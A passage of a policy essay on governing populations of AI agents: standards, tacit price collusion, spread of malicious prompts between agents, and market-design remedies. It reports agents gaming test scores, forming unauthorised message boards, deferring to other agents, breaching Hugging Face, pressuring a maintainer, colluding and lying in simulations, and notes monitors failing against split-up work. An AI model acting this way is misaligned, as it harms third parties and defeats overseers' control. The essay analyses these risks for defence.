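| OWASP threat-modelling guide, April 2025 | A multi-agent system | Exploited trust, rogue agents | A method for identifying threats | Voluntary |
| NIST control overlays, in development | A type of AI system | Multi-agent overlay proposed | Controls tailored from SP 800-53 | Guidelines |
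| NIST incident practices, October 2026 | An organisation that trains or tests advanced agents | Unauthorised coordination | Restricted channels, monitoring, shutdown, reporting | Voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum brief, June 2026 | Each actor and the layers it controls | Misplaced trust, malicious inputs that spread | Isolation, least privilege, human checkpoints | Voluntary |
| Singapore's framework, January 2026 | An organisation that deploys agents | Cascades, unintended coordination | Limits on agents, human accountability, technical controls | Voluntary |

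The table leaves out NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) because it is a programme, not a set of controls. It is also the NIST effort that covers the agent ecosystem most broadly. It aims to support shared protocols and voluntary, industry-led guidelines, and it funds research on agent identity. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists confidence in agents and their ability to work together as the initiative's goals, but not competition between the agents' owners.

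### One organisation at a time

Critics of these documents object that almost all of them regulate one model, one provider or one deployer, so nobody is responsible for what happens between them. They say the same of the EU AI Act, which is binding. The Act has no separate category for agents and treats them as AI systems. Its duties fall mainly on the provider that develops a system, the deployer that uses it, and the provider of any general-purpose model it is built on. The Act does regulate "systemic risk", but defines it as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models, whereas in finance the term usually refers to failures that spread from one institution to another.

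The EU AI Act creates legal duties to consider how AI systems interact, which the voluntary documents cannot do. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. Article 72 requires providers to monitor these systems after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems.

These requirements apply only to systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. That includes systems that price life and health insurance for individuals, but not those that price ordinary consumer goods. Each provider also analyses only its own system. Two providers could accurately report that their pricing agents respond sensibly to each other, with no sign in either report that customers were overpaying.

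Technical standards have the same limitation, because they too apply to individual providers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write voluntary standards to support the Act. Once the European Commission has cited one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

Standards can cover a whole ecosystem if someone makes them a condition of entry. The major payment card companies, for example, require every merchant that accepts their cards to follow a common data security standard, which dates from 2004. A merchant with poor security endangers customers, banks and other merchants, and the shared requirement addresses this risk even when a merchant doesn't see the benefit. A marketplace could similarly admit only agents that meet a security standard.

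The card industry also shows the limits of this reply. When someone pays by card, the merchant's bank pays a fee to the cardholder's bank and normally passes the cost on to the merchant. These fees can be too high even if every merchant and bank has perfect security. The EU addressed them with a market rule, a 2015 regulation that caps them at 0.2% of the payment for consumer debit cards and 0.3% for consumer credit cards. The security standard and the fee cap cover much the same businesses, but neither could replace the other.

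### Auditing the pricing agents

Suppose two retailers' pricing agents have settled on a high price. Both retailers have carefully followed the allied guidance, and an auditor checks them against its controls.

| Control | What the auditor finds | Effect on the high price |
|---|---|---|
| A unique identity for each agent | The marketplace knows which agent set each price | None |
| Least privilege | Each agent can change only its own retailer's prices | None |
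| Logs of actions and tool use | The logs are complete | None, though they may help investigators later |
| Checks for goal drift | The goal is still to maximise margin, as approved | None |
| Alerts for unusual behaviour | The system works and has raised no alerts | None, or it may protect the price |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | A manager approves large price changes | Probably none, since the price is profitable |
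| Tests with other agents present | Each retailer has run some | Could reveal the problem |
| Explicit "do-not-do" rules | Each agent has a list | Potentially large, if the list forbids collusion |

Both retailers pass, but most of the controls have no effect on the price because they protect something else. NIST's overlays, for example, are intended to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and nobody has stolen, corrupted or blocked any information here. The Frontier Model Forum's brief covers accidental harm to an agent's users, but the user of a pricing agent is the retailer, which isn't harmed.

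The alerts could even make things worse for customers by blocking the return of competition. If an agent has charged about $20 for three months, the monitoring system will probably treat $20 as normal. A sudden cut to $15 would be a 25% change, which might trigger an alert or a pause.

Restricting communication, as NIST and its partners recommend, wouldn't help much either. The agents coordinate through public prices, and retailers can't hide those from each other without hiding them from shoppers. A marketplace could delay the price data it supplies to sellers' software, much as RealPage's settlement requires the company to use old rental data. But a seller's agent could still visit shop pages and read the current prices.

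Testing is more promising. The allied guidance advises organisations to vary the "presence or absence of other agents" when they evaluate an agent. A retailer could put two copies of its pricing agent in a simulated market, much as Fish and colleagues did, and see whether prices rise. It would need an estimate of the competitive price to recognise a failure, but the guidance doesn't ask for one. The result might change if a rival used a different model or prompt.

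The "do-not-do" list in the allied guidance could lower the price. When Keppo and colleagues told simulated pricing agents not to collude, prices fell close to cost. But the guidance leaves each organisation to decide what to forbid. A seller that profits from the high price has little reason to add the instruction, and an auditor can't fail the seller for leaving it out unless the standard requires it.

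Incident response probably wouldn't begin either. Under NIST's definition, a control incident requires agents to take uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies or controls. These agents were told to maximise margin and stayed within their permissions. If a retailer adopted a policy against tacit collusion, a breach might count as an incident. Without such a policy, neither retailer would have grounds under that definition to notify the government or the customers who overpaid.

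## Attacks and misbehaviour that spread between agents

Security controls do little about a high price that both retailers profit from. They work much better against harm that one agent passes to another, because an operator that protects its own agent also protects every agent that its agent would otherwise have infected.

### The arithmetic of contagion

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number R, the average number of new infections each infected person causes. Among agents, an infection can be a malicious instruction, a false belief or a harmful plan that an agent accepts and passes on. If an infected agent contacts 10 others and each has a 15% chance of catching the infection, R is 10 × 0.15 = 1.5. The first agent infects 1.5 others on average, those infect 2.25, and the tenth round adds about 58. A control that halves the 15% chance brings R down to 0.75. Each round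 is then smaller than the last on average, and the outbreak reaches an average of four agents, including the first, before it dies out.

Only some operators have to install the control, and the others benefit without doing anything. Suppose agents meet at random and the control makes an agent half as likely to catch the infection. If a share v of agents has the control, R is 1.5 × (1 − v/2), which falls below 1 once v exceeds two-thirds. If the control gives complete immunity, R is 1.5 × (1 − v), and v only has to exceed one-third.

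*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) splits the number of contacts into how often an infected agent passes something on and how long it keeps doing so. Operators can therefore lower R by closing channels between agents, making agents more resistant, or quarantining infected ones sooner. Making the first failure rarer doesn't change R, and in a large population it may not delay an infection for long. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of starting an infection, a million independent decisions have a 63% chance of starting at least one.

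This arithmetic assumes that each contact has its own independent chance of transmission. But agents may adopt a belief only after hearing it from several contacts, as some people do. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that beliefs spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's contacts are also connected to one another, than in random ones, which is a sign of this pattern. Stopping the source may not be enough to reverse the spread. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a few adversarial agents could push a group past a tipping point, and the group kept its new position after the manipulation ended.

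### Vaccines and warnings

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Peigné and colleagues in which seven agents ran a simulated chemical research facility. Malicious prompts could spread from one compromised agent through the others and cause an explosion. The researchers tested two "vaccines", which were invented memories given to every agent. The passive vaccine was a memory of safely refusing a malicious prompt, and the active vaccine also included a memory of warning the other agents.

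Without a vaccine, the facility exploded 23.3% of the time. The passive vaccine reduced this to 16.7%, and the active one more than halved it, to 10%. The agents' acceptance of unusual but harmless requests hardly changed, at 87.1% without a vaccine, 87.5% with the passive one and 87.6% with the active one. The active vaccine was therefore a fairly effective way to lower R, though a 10% chance of an explosion is still far too high for a real laboratory.

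In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues got better results from a simple warning. They first had a language model rewrite the most successful messages over many generations to produce ones that spread well. Some messages carried an ideology, from love of whales to AI supremacy, and others told agents to do something, such as advertise a cryptocurrency or delete a user's files.

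In one test of the second kind, agents met in pairs and remembered nothing between meetings except what they had saved in files. An agent that had copied the message into its own standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time. At that rate, two contacts per agent are enough to push R above 1. An agent that had saved the message in an ordinary file infected the next one 17% of the time, so it would need six contacts.

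The researchers then added a paragraph to the agents' instructions warning them about self-spreading ideas. This made the agents almost completely immune, even when the researchers bred new messages to overcome the warning. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the message.

Harmful messages generally spread less well than harmless ones. The researchers couldn't breed an effective message for a replica of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, unless the message also used conventional malware. They found no evidence that messages had spread very successfully on the real site, and they conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited". However, they bred their messages mainly against two small, fast models, and a more capable model wasn't always safer. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action messages as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

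A warning about self-spreading ideas may also fail when agents pick up bad behaviour without anyone sending a suspicious message. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) tested this with three agents that repeatedly played games in which selfish play hurts the group. The agents drifted towards antisocial behaviour, and repeating their original instructions often made the drift worse. It worked better to reinforce traits the model already had.

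### Continuing another agent's work

An agent may refuse a harmful request but still finish harmful work that another agent has started. Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested this in 20 simulated workplace scenarios, on topics such as refunds and medical privacy. Each model received a legitimate task, a direct request to do something harmful, or a record of unfinished work in which the harmful action came next. With the unfinished work, the only new instruction was "Continue". The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful action.

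| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A developer that tested only direct requests would therefore overestimate how well these models resist contagion. The exact figures are uncertain because each comes from only 20 runs. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of almost 14%. The experiment also covered only one handover, not a chain of them, so it doesn't give a value for R.

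These models did much worse than the warned agents in *Mind Viruses*, probably in part because Wu and colleagues presented the harmful plan as the model's own earlier work, whereas the warned agents received it in a message from another agent. Wu and colleagues point out that a sender with a verified identity can still pass on a harmful plan, which matters for security standards that rely on authenticated messages. They recommend that an agent taking over a task check again whether it has permission for each consequential action.

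### Agents that coordinated during tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they had created a shared message board. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then examined the incident at OpenAI's offices. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

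Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve within the rules. They aimed to find out how the test calculated their scores so that they could fake a pass. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in quickly.

This apparently very high rate of transmission probably overstates how willing a random agent would have been to join. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. Most of the agents that saw the board also ran on the same model, so some of what looks like contagion may be correlated failure.

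OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind the incident: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. In one case, an agent recognised that an action was unauthorised and paused, but went ahead when another agent told it to. Other agents left the board, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

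It is still unclear why the agents deferred to each other so readily. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication came from training its models to work with other agents. Wijk and colleagues could not check this because the agreed scope of their investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training. METR had wanted outside investigators to examine that question, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

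The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a smaller incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

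AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

### What containment would have stopped

Ordinary security would probably have prevented most of what happened at AISI. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and nobody was monitoring the exercise live. When a general security alert went off, staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring.

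OpenAI also missed several chances to stop its agents. An internal team noticed activity on an earlier message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on June 27 led staff back to the board, but they decided the test could continue. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring of models' reasoning to the test. When the company later ran its current monitoring system on the records, it found the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

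Isolation is a less convincing answer, because OpenAI had already isolated the agents and tested the barriers. When the company accidentally wiped the first message board during repairs, the agents built another within days. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) argue that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

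If OpenAI is right about the effect of its training, part of the remedy is up to the developer rather than whoever installs the controls. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but this could go wrong too. Anderson describes how Claude lied and formed cartels in a simulated business competition after Anthropic trained it to run businesses and to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out that training. A security standard could require developers to test how easily their agents defer to others, but it would be hard to decide how much deference is right.

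Both incidents are weaker evidence about agent populations than one would expect from the number of agents, because in each, one organisation ran all the agents and could switch them off. If 1,200 agents with different principals had gathered on a public website, each operator could have stopped only its own agents and might not have known about the rest.

Monitoring also failed in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, but this time because the attackers had split up the work. Anderson cites research showing that monitors fail against this tactic when they examine each agent's record separately, which, as far as he knows, all current monitoring does. The most direct remedy is to connect the records of several agents, which is again a security control.

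### Whether incentives would have made a difference

Market rules would have done little to restrain the agents in these tests, because the agents had no money to lose to a fine or an entry fee. A penalty for OpenAI might have encouraged it to monitor the test more closely, although it already had strong reasons not to hack another company.

The test's scoring is a better target for mechanism design. Suppose an agent has an impossible task. If it scores 0 for admitting this and has a 5% chance of scoring 1 by cheating, it averages 0.05 by cheating. If it instead scores 0.1 for correctly reporting that the task is impossible, honesty gives it a higher average score than cheating. OpenAI is adopting a version of this idea by rewarding models in training when they identify a broken task or stop safely.

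This remedy assumes that each agent cares about its own score, but some agents at OpenAI seemed to care about the group's success as well. Wijk and colleagues found that agents volunteered to gather information for others through experiments that risked failing their own task. Many believed they had already failed and so had little to lose, but others took risks that offered them no benefit.

Incentives matter more when separate operators must pay for their own defences. In the earlier example, with R at 1.5 and a control that gives complete immunity, infection stops growing once a third of agents have the control. The next operator then gains little by paying for it, so coverage may stay at about a third. If an attacker later finds a message that spreads 30% of the time instead of 15%, R becomes 10 × 0.3 × 2/3 = 2 and infection grows again. To prevent this, two-thirds of agents would have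 needed the control in advance. A platform could ensure that by requiring the control for entry.

Operators would probably add a one-paragraph warning without such a rule, because it costs almost nothing. They have less reason to pay for live monitoring, or for isolation that slows legitimate work. A platform could also charge for messages or limit their number, which would reduce contacts between agents. Either measure would also help against ordinary spam, which Papadopoulos and colleagues think may be an easier way to spread a goal on a social network than a self-copying message.

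*Interactive Alignment* (2026) suggests that an independent body could register high-risk protocols and require more containment, logging and incident reporting as the agents' capabilities increase. Without a requirement, operators are unlikely to report incidents, because reporting may embarrass them and mostly benefits others. An operator that finds an infected agent can quietly switch it off, but other operators whose agents received the same message need to know about the infection.

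## The argument for market and mechanism design

Advocates of market and mechanism design argue that regulation should target the rules of interaction between agents, because some harms come from agents doing what their principals want. An operator that keeps quiet about an infected agent is acting in its own interest, and so is a seller whose agent keeps prices high. They reason that no control on a single agent forbids such harms, but that changing the payoffs or the rules changes what the agents do.

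Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) come close to this position in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*. They argue that undesirable behaviour can be rational under the wrong rules, so designers have to align the market as well as the agents that trade in it. Their title suggests that even they consider market design one layer among several.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is easy to support. Pricing agents that collude earn their owners more money, which is what the owners asked for. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a similar problem in bargaining. People often get a better deal by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than they are, and they can choose an AI negotiator's preferences much more freely than a human's. Suppose a bicycle is worth $200 to a buyer and $100 to its seller. A buyer's agent that refuses to pay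 more than $110 will get her a bargain if the seller's agent gives in. But if the seller's agent refuses anything below $190, there is no sale, and the owners lose $100 of value between them even though both agents did exactly as instructed.

Some harms without an attacker, however, need only an ordinary control on one agent. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models on 828 economic decisions, such as placing trades and setting wages. In one group of tests, an investment agent had a target for returns and a limit on its holdings. When nobody asked the agents to exceed the limit, two models still did so in 92% and 94% of their actions. When a user openly asked for a breach, none of the eight complied. Pressure to perform was more dangerous here than a bad request, but trading software can prevent such breaches by rejecting any order above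 the limit.

The second premise is too strong. Keppo and colleagues tested an instruction not to collude, which is a control on a single agent, and it worked in simulation. For collusion, the premise has to be weakened to the claim that no seller has a good reason to add the control and others can't easily verify it.

The premise is closer to true for overload, as on the booking site described earlier. Whether four requests a minute from one agent is too many depends on how many other agents there are, which the agent's designer can't know in advance.

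Inverso and colleagues support the third premise with two ways of running a stock exchange. Most exchanges match orders continuously, and when two orders offer the same price, the earlier one is filled first. Suppose a trader has offered to sell a share for $100, and news then makes it worth $101. The first agent to buy it gains $1, and an agent a thousandth of a second slower gains nothing. Traders therefore spend heavily on speed.

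In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects the orders that arrive within a short interval and treats them as simultaneous. Agents that want the share must now outbid each other, which pushes its price towards $101. Their goals haven't changed, but speed has lost most of its value. Prices may adjust less smoothly, however.

Changing the rules can also make things worse. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated a prediction market in which a monitor gathered evidence about whether datasets had been released. Paying the monitor for each report rather than for new evidence filled the record with repeats, and the number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world.

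The argument therefore shows that regulating each agent separately leaves out something important, but only for population-level risks that fit its premises, and not all of them do. It gives no reason to neglect security against an attack that spreads from agent to agent.

### Principals and hidden actions

Economists have a standard model of what goes wrong when one party acts for another. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates it with a gold mine. The owner sees how much gold a worker finds but not how hard the worker tries. A good result is worth $2,000 and a bad one $500. The good result comes two-thirds of the time with hard work and one-third of the time with shirking.

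If the worker's pay doesn't depend on the result, he shirks, and the owner earns at most $1,000 on average, even if she pays him nothing. A bonus of $100 for a good result is just enough to make hard work worthwhile. The owner's average profit rises to about $1,433, although she still can't see what the worker does.

Rauba and colleagues apply this to a supervising agent that delegates work to others. The supervisor can't see everything the other agents have read or how they reached their answers, and checking it all would defeat the purpose of delegating. This allows two problems familiar to economists. One is moral hazard, or hidden action, as when an agent secretly pursues a goal of its own. The other is adverse selection, or hidden information, as when an unsafe agent behaves well until somebody trusts it with more power.

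A designer can respond with a decision rule, which limits what can happen, or a transfer rule, which changes who pays whom. A batch auction is a decision rule, and the miner's bonus is a transfer rule.

In an agent population, the chain is usually longer. A marketplace sets rules for businesses, and each business instructs its agents. If the marketplace fines a colluding agent, the business pays, so the fine works only if the business cares about the money and can control the agent. Hadfield and Koh doubt that a business can always control its agents. They compare specifying an AI system's goals to writing an incomplete contract, because nobody can foresee every situation. A business may therefore have a strong reason to prevent collusion and still not know how.

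### Designing a market for agents

The fullest proposals come from two papers by researchers at Google DeepMind. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade. Such an economy can be built intentionally or emerge by accident, and its boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable. They expect that, by default, it will emerge by accident and the boundary will be highly permeable, so that in practice agents simply join the existing economy.

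Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, turn this into a safety plan. They worry that many limited agents could together reach the general abilities people usually imagine in a single system, perhaps without anyone noticing. Their plan has four layers: market design, baseline safety for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Market design is the primary layer, but an agent must meet the second layer's requirements before it can enter the market, including resistance to attack and a reliable way to stop it. The leading proposal for market design therefore includes much of what advocates of security standards want.

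The first instrument is insulation. Agents in the market get outside data only through approved channels, and a person checks their consequential actions before they affect the real world. A separate currency for agents could also slow the spread of a crash. But the market is useful only if it can affect the outside world, and any channel through which it does so could also transmit harm. Human checks may fail if agents make more requests than people can read.

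The second is a charge on externalities. *Distributional AGI Safety* gives the example of a database that many agents share and search. An agent that fills it with redundant text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. The proposed remedy is a fee that software calculates from each new entry's similarity to existing ones, so an entry that is 95% redundant costs a lot to add and a mostly original one costs little.

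Suppose a completely redundant entry costs 1,000 other agents a tenth of a cent each, or $1 in total, and the harm is proportional to the redundancy. An entry that is 95% redundant then does $0.95 of harm. If the fee equals the harm, an agent that gains $0.20 from this entry won't add it, though it would if adding it were free. The agent will still add an entry that is 10% redundant and worth $0.40 to it, because the fee is only $0.10. The agent doesn't need to care about the others, since the fee makes it pay for the harm it does to them. Economists call such a fee a Pigouvian tax.

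The fee depends on a good measure of redundancy. Two agents that independently confirm a fact may write nearly identical entries, but the second entry is still valuable. An agent might also reword old material to make it look new. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that different problems would need different measures of value. They also suggest very small taxes on interactions between agents to discourage spam.

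Some resources need to be shared fairly as well as protected from overuse. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving every user the same amount of virtual currency, which their agents can spend in auctions. In the earlier example of a gym where the fastest agents get all the places, each member could receive 100 credits a month. Someone who can only come on Monday evenings would bid most of her credits on that class, and a member with a flexible schedule would save his. Speed would no longer matter, though a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly. The gym would have to give credits to members, not agents, or a member could get extra credits by creating more agents.

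Circuit breakers deal with trouble that develops too fast for people to follow. Tomašev and colleagues propose triggers such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group accumulating computing power. The response might start with a higher fee or a limit on a few agents, and escalate to pausing all non-essential activity until someone has analysed the cause. Stock exchanges already use simpler versions.

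If agents know that trading stops at 1,000 transactions a minute, they may learn to make 999. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want some of these triggers to be hidden and to change over time. Inverso and colleagues want the rules of a market to be explicit, so that researchers can work out in advance what behaviour they reward. The two demands are compatible if the market publishes its penalties, which deter only participants who know about them, and hides some of the triggers for its alarms, which can work without participants' knowledge.

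Reputation and certification help buyers identify safer agents. Suppose a carefully tested agent costs its owner $12 per job and an untested one costs $10. If buyers can't tell them apart, they will pay the same for both, perhaps $11, and the owner of the tested agent will lose money and leave. This is adverse selection again, and it leads to a race to the bottom in safety. If buyers trust a certificate and will pay $13 for a certified agent, testing becomes profitable. But this works only if buyers care about the risks the certificate covers. A shopper will pay more for an agent that is less likely to lose her money, but probably not for one less likely to overload a public office.

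### How large a stake?

Some harms are so serious that market designers would rather prevent them than charge a fee for them. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent deposit a stake before it accepts high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the stake goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool.

Suppose a harmful act earns an agent's owner 200, and the market detects it with probability p. If the owner forfeits a stake S when caught but keeps the gain, the act earns 200 − p × S on average. The stake deters the act only if S is greater than 200/p, which is 2,000 for a 10% chance of detection and 10,000 for a 2% chance.

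*ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a paper on accountability in supply chains, gives a second formula for cases where detection also reverses the gain. The stake must then exceed 200 × (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance of detection. That is 1,800 when p is 10% and 9,800 when p is 2%, so taking back the gain makes little difference when detection is rare. Both formulas assume that the owner is indifferent to risk and acts only once.

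Collusion can raise or lower the required stake. If four owners share the gain of 200 and each has a separate stake, 500 each is enough when the chance of detection is 10%. But if they cover for one another and that chance falls to 2%, each stake must exceed 2,500.

The chance of detection also depends on the offence. *AgentCity* (2026), which proposes a system of government for agent economies, puts the chance of catching an agent that manipulates timing at about zero under its weakest checks and above 90% under its strongest. A stake can't deter an offence that nobody can detect. Stakes are much better suited to fraud than to tacit collusion on prices, which may be almost undetectable because a high price alone doesn't prove a breach.

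Large stakes can be costly for honest agents because the overseer may confiscate them by mistake. If it wrongly confiscates 1% of honest agents' stakes, a stake of 10,000 costs an honest agent an average of 100 per task. Such mistakes also weaken the deterrent, because agents can lose their stakes even if they behave honestly. If a guilty agent has a 2% chance of losing its stake and an innocent one has a 1% chance, misconduct adds only one percentage point to the risk, so the stake must exceed 20,000 to deter misconduct that gains the agent 200.

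Reputation seems a cheaper deterrent because an agent with a good record has future business to lose, but the cost of replacing the agent limits how much it deters. If an owner can replace a disgraced agent with an equally trusted one for 50, exposure costs the owner at most 50, however valuable the old record was. Even certain detection would then deter only acts that gain less than 50, and a 10% chance of detection only those that gain less than 5.

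Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli model this choice in more detail in *Tempting the Agent* (2026). In their model, replacing an identity can take a lot of effort even when registering a new name is free, because the agent has to rebuild trust. They also find that a good reputation gives the agent more future income to protect, but leads customers to entrust it with more money, which makes stealing more tempting.

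A version of the calculation with invented numbers shows what a stake costs an honest business. An agent handles $1,000 for its customers. Its owner could earn a 5% fee honestly or steal 80% of the money, and starting again after a theft would cost $50. Each dollar of stake costs the owner two cents, because that dollar can't be used for anything else.

With a stake of S, theft earns 800 − S − 50, and honesty earns 50 − 0.02S before other costs. Theft is more profitable this period unless S is at least about $714. Locking up that much money costs the honest owner about $14, or 29% of the fee. This assumes that a thief always loses the stake. Imperfect detection would raise the required stake, while the prospect of future honest income would lower it.

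In these calculations, the incentives depend heavily on detection and identity. Better logs and monitoring can raise the chance of detection, and raising it from 2% to 10% cuts the necessary stake by four-fifths. Tying every agent to a verified owner stops the owner from escaping a bad record by renaming the agent. Gatta and colleagues point out that ERC-8004, a proposed blockchain standard for agents, supplies a lasting identifier but does not necessarily reveal who is economically responsible. Monitoring and verified ownership are both security controls, so a market that relies on stakes or reputation needs good security first.

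### Would agents respond to incentives?

Mechanism design assumes that participants pursue their own gains, but language models don't always. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who only wanted money would accept any positive offer. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies have found that language models reject low offers, as people do, unless someone tells them to maximise their earnings.

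The language a game is presented in can affect agents' behaviour as much as the payoffs do. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compared models playing repeated games in English and Vietnamese with the same payoffs. Models that did better in one language often did worse in the other. In one Vietnamese version, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have misread the units and made its penalties as large as possible.

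Models may also fail to adjust to what the other players do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and choose how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so the group gains 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. People usually start by contributing about half their tokens, then give less as the rounds go on. The language models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and didn't drop even in the last round, when contributing could no longer encourage future cooperation. Teo concludes that the models don't revise their beliefs about the other players during a game. A rule that works only once agents have learned from experience might therefore fail. Teo tested only small models from the Qwen 2.5 family, which are now old, so this is weak evidence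 about the agents that businesses would use today.

Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train these agents to optimise objectives, so the economic model may fit them better than it fits people. This is only partly convincing, because a developer sets the training objective before the agent enters any market, and that objective need not include the owner's bank balance. In *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that had limited resources and needed energy to keep running began to produce, trade and negotiate without any economic instructions. This offers some support for the reply because it suggests that agents respond to scarcity, but a fine on their owner would put less direct pressure on them.

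A better reply is that the incentive can work on the agent's owner. A retailer that faces a large fine has a reason to test its agent, change its instructions or switch it off, even if the agent itself doesn't respond to fines. Decision rules depend even less on how agents respond. A site that accepts only four requests a minute from each customer enforces that limit even if an agent doesn't understand it. Inverso and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Gode and Sunder in which the structure of a market produced important results even with extremely simple traders.

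The way researchers present a rule also affects what a test can show. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests five classical mechanisms by describing them in the prompt. The results show how a model reacts to reading about a rule, not how it would react to a market enforcing it.

### Copies of the same agent

Markets tolerate individual mistakes when the mistakes are independent. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents each misjudge a product's value by $10, with equal chances of guessing too high or too low. Their average error will typically be about 30 cents. If the agents are copies that all make the same mistake, the average error is $10, and the price may move with it. Hadfield and Koh warn that prices may stop reflecting what people want if AI shoppers share a bias.

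Copies also cause problems for rules that require agents to act differently from one another. For example, 300 agents could spread their visits to a booking site over an hour by each picking a minute at random. This requires them to choose independently, and *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) suggests that agents with the same information may not do so well enough.

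A market can partly correct for this by counting something other than agents. Chen and colleagues recommend counting agreement among copies of one agent as a single source of evidence. The operator could also assign the minutes itself, which would make random choice unnecessary.

Deciding what a copy of an agent owes is harder. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated a market in which 16 providers were each copied once and served eight customers. Under the first set of rules, each copy was a new supplier with its own duties and income. Under the second, it was extra capacity that the original's owner licensed out. Under the third, it was a successor that shared the original's duties but didn't inherit its money. The agents completed the same 64 tasks in the same way each time, but the market had 40 economic participants under the first and third sets of rules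 and 24 under the second.

A market that requires deposits would have to make the same choice. If each copy counts as a new participant, it needs its own deposit. If it counts as licensed capacity, the owner's deposit might have to cover whatever a hundred copies do at once. Nothing failed in Gurney and Morstatter's simulation, so it can't show which arrangement handles failure better.

### What the designer knows and wants

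To set the database fee correctly, the operator has to know how much harm a redundant entry does. To set a stake, it has to estimate the gain from misconduct and the chance of detecting it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), another proposal for governing agent economies, leaves two such problems to future research: how much to confiscate, and how to ensure honest agents of every type still profit from taking part.

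Some rules need much less information. In the second-price auction described earlier, the seller doesn't have to know what the lamp is worth to anyone. A booking site can raise its charge gradually until the overload stops, without knowing why each agent wants a table. Collusion is harder to address because the operator has to recognise when a price is too high, while costs and demand keep changing.

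The designer may also want the wrong thing. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale might earn more when prices are high, so it may have little incentive to stop collusion. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, favour using markets and institutions to align agents, but list regulatory capture, collusion, fake identities and manipulated reputations among the problems they bring. Tomašev and colleagues add that a powerful group of agents could capture the infrastructure meant to govern it.

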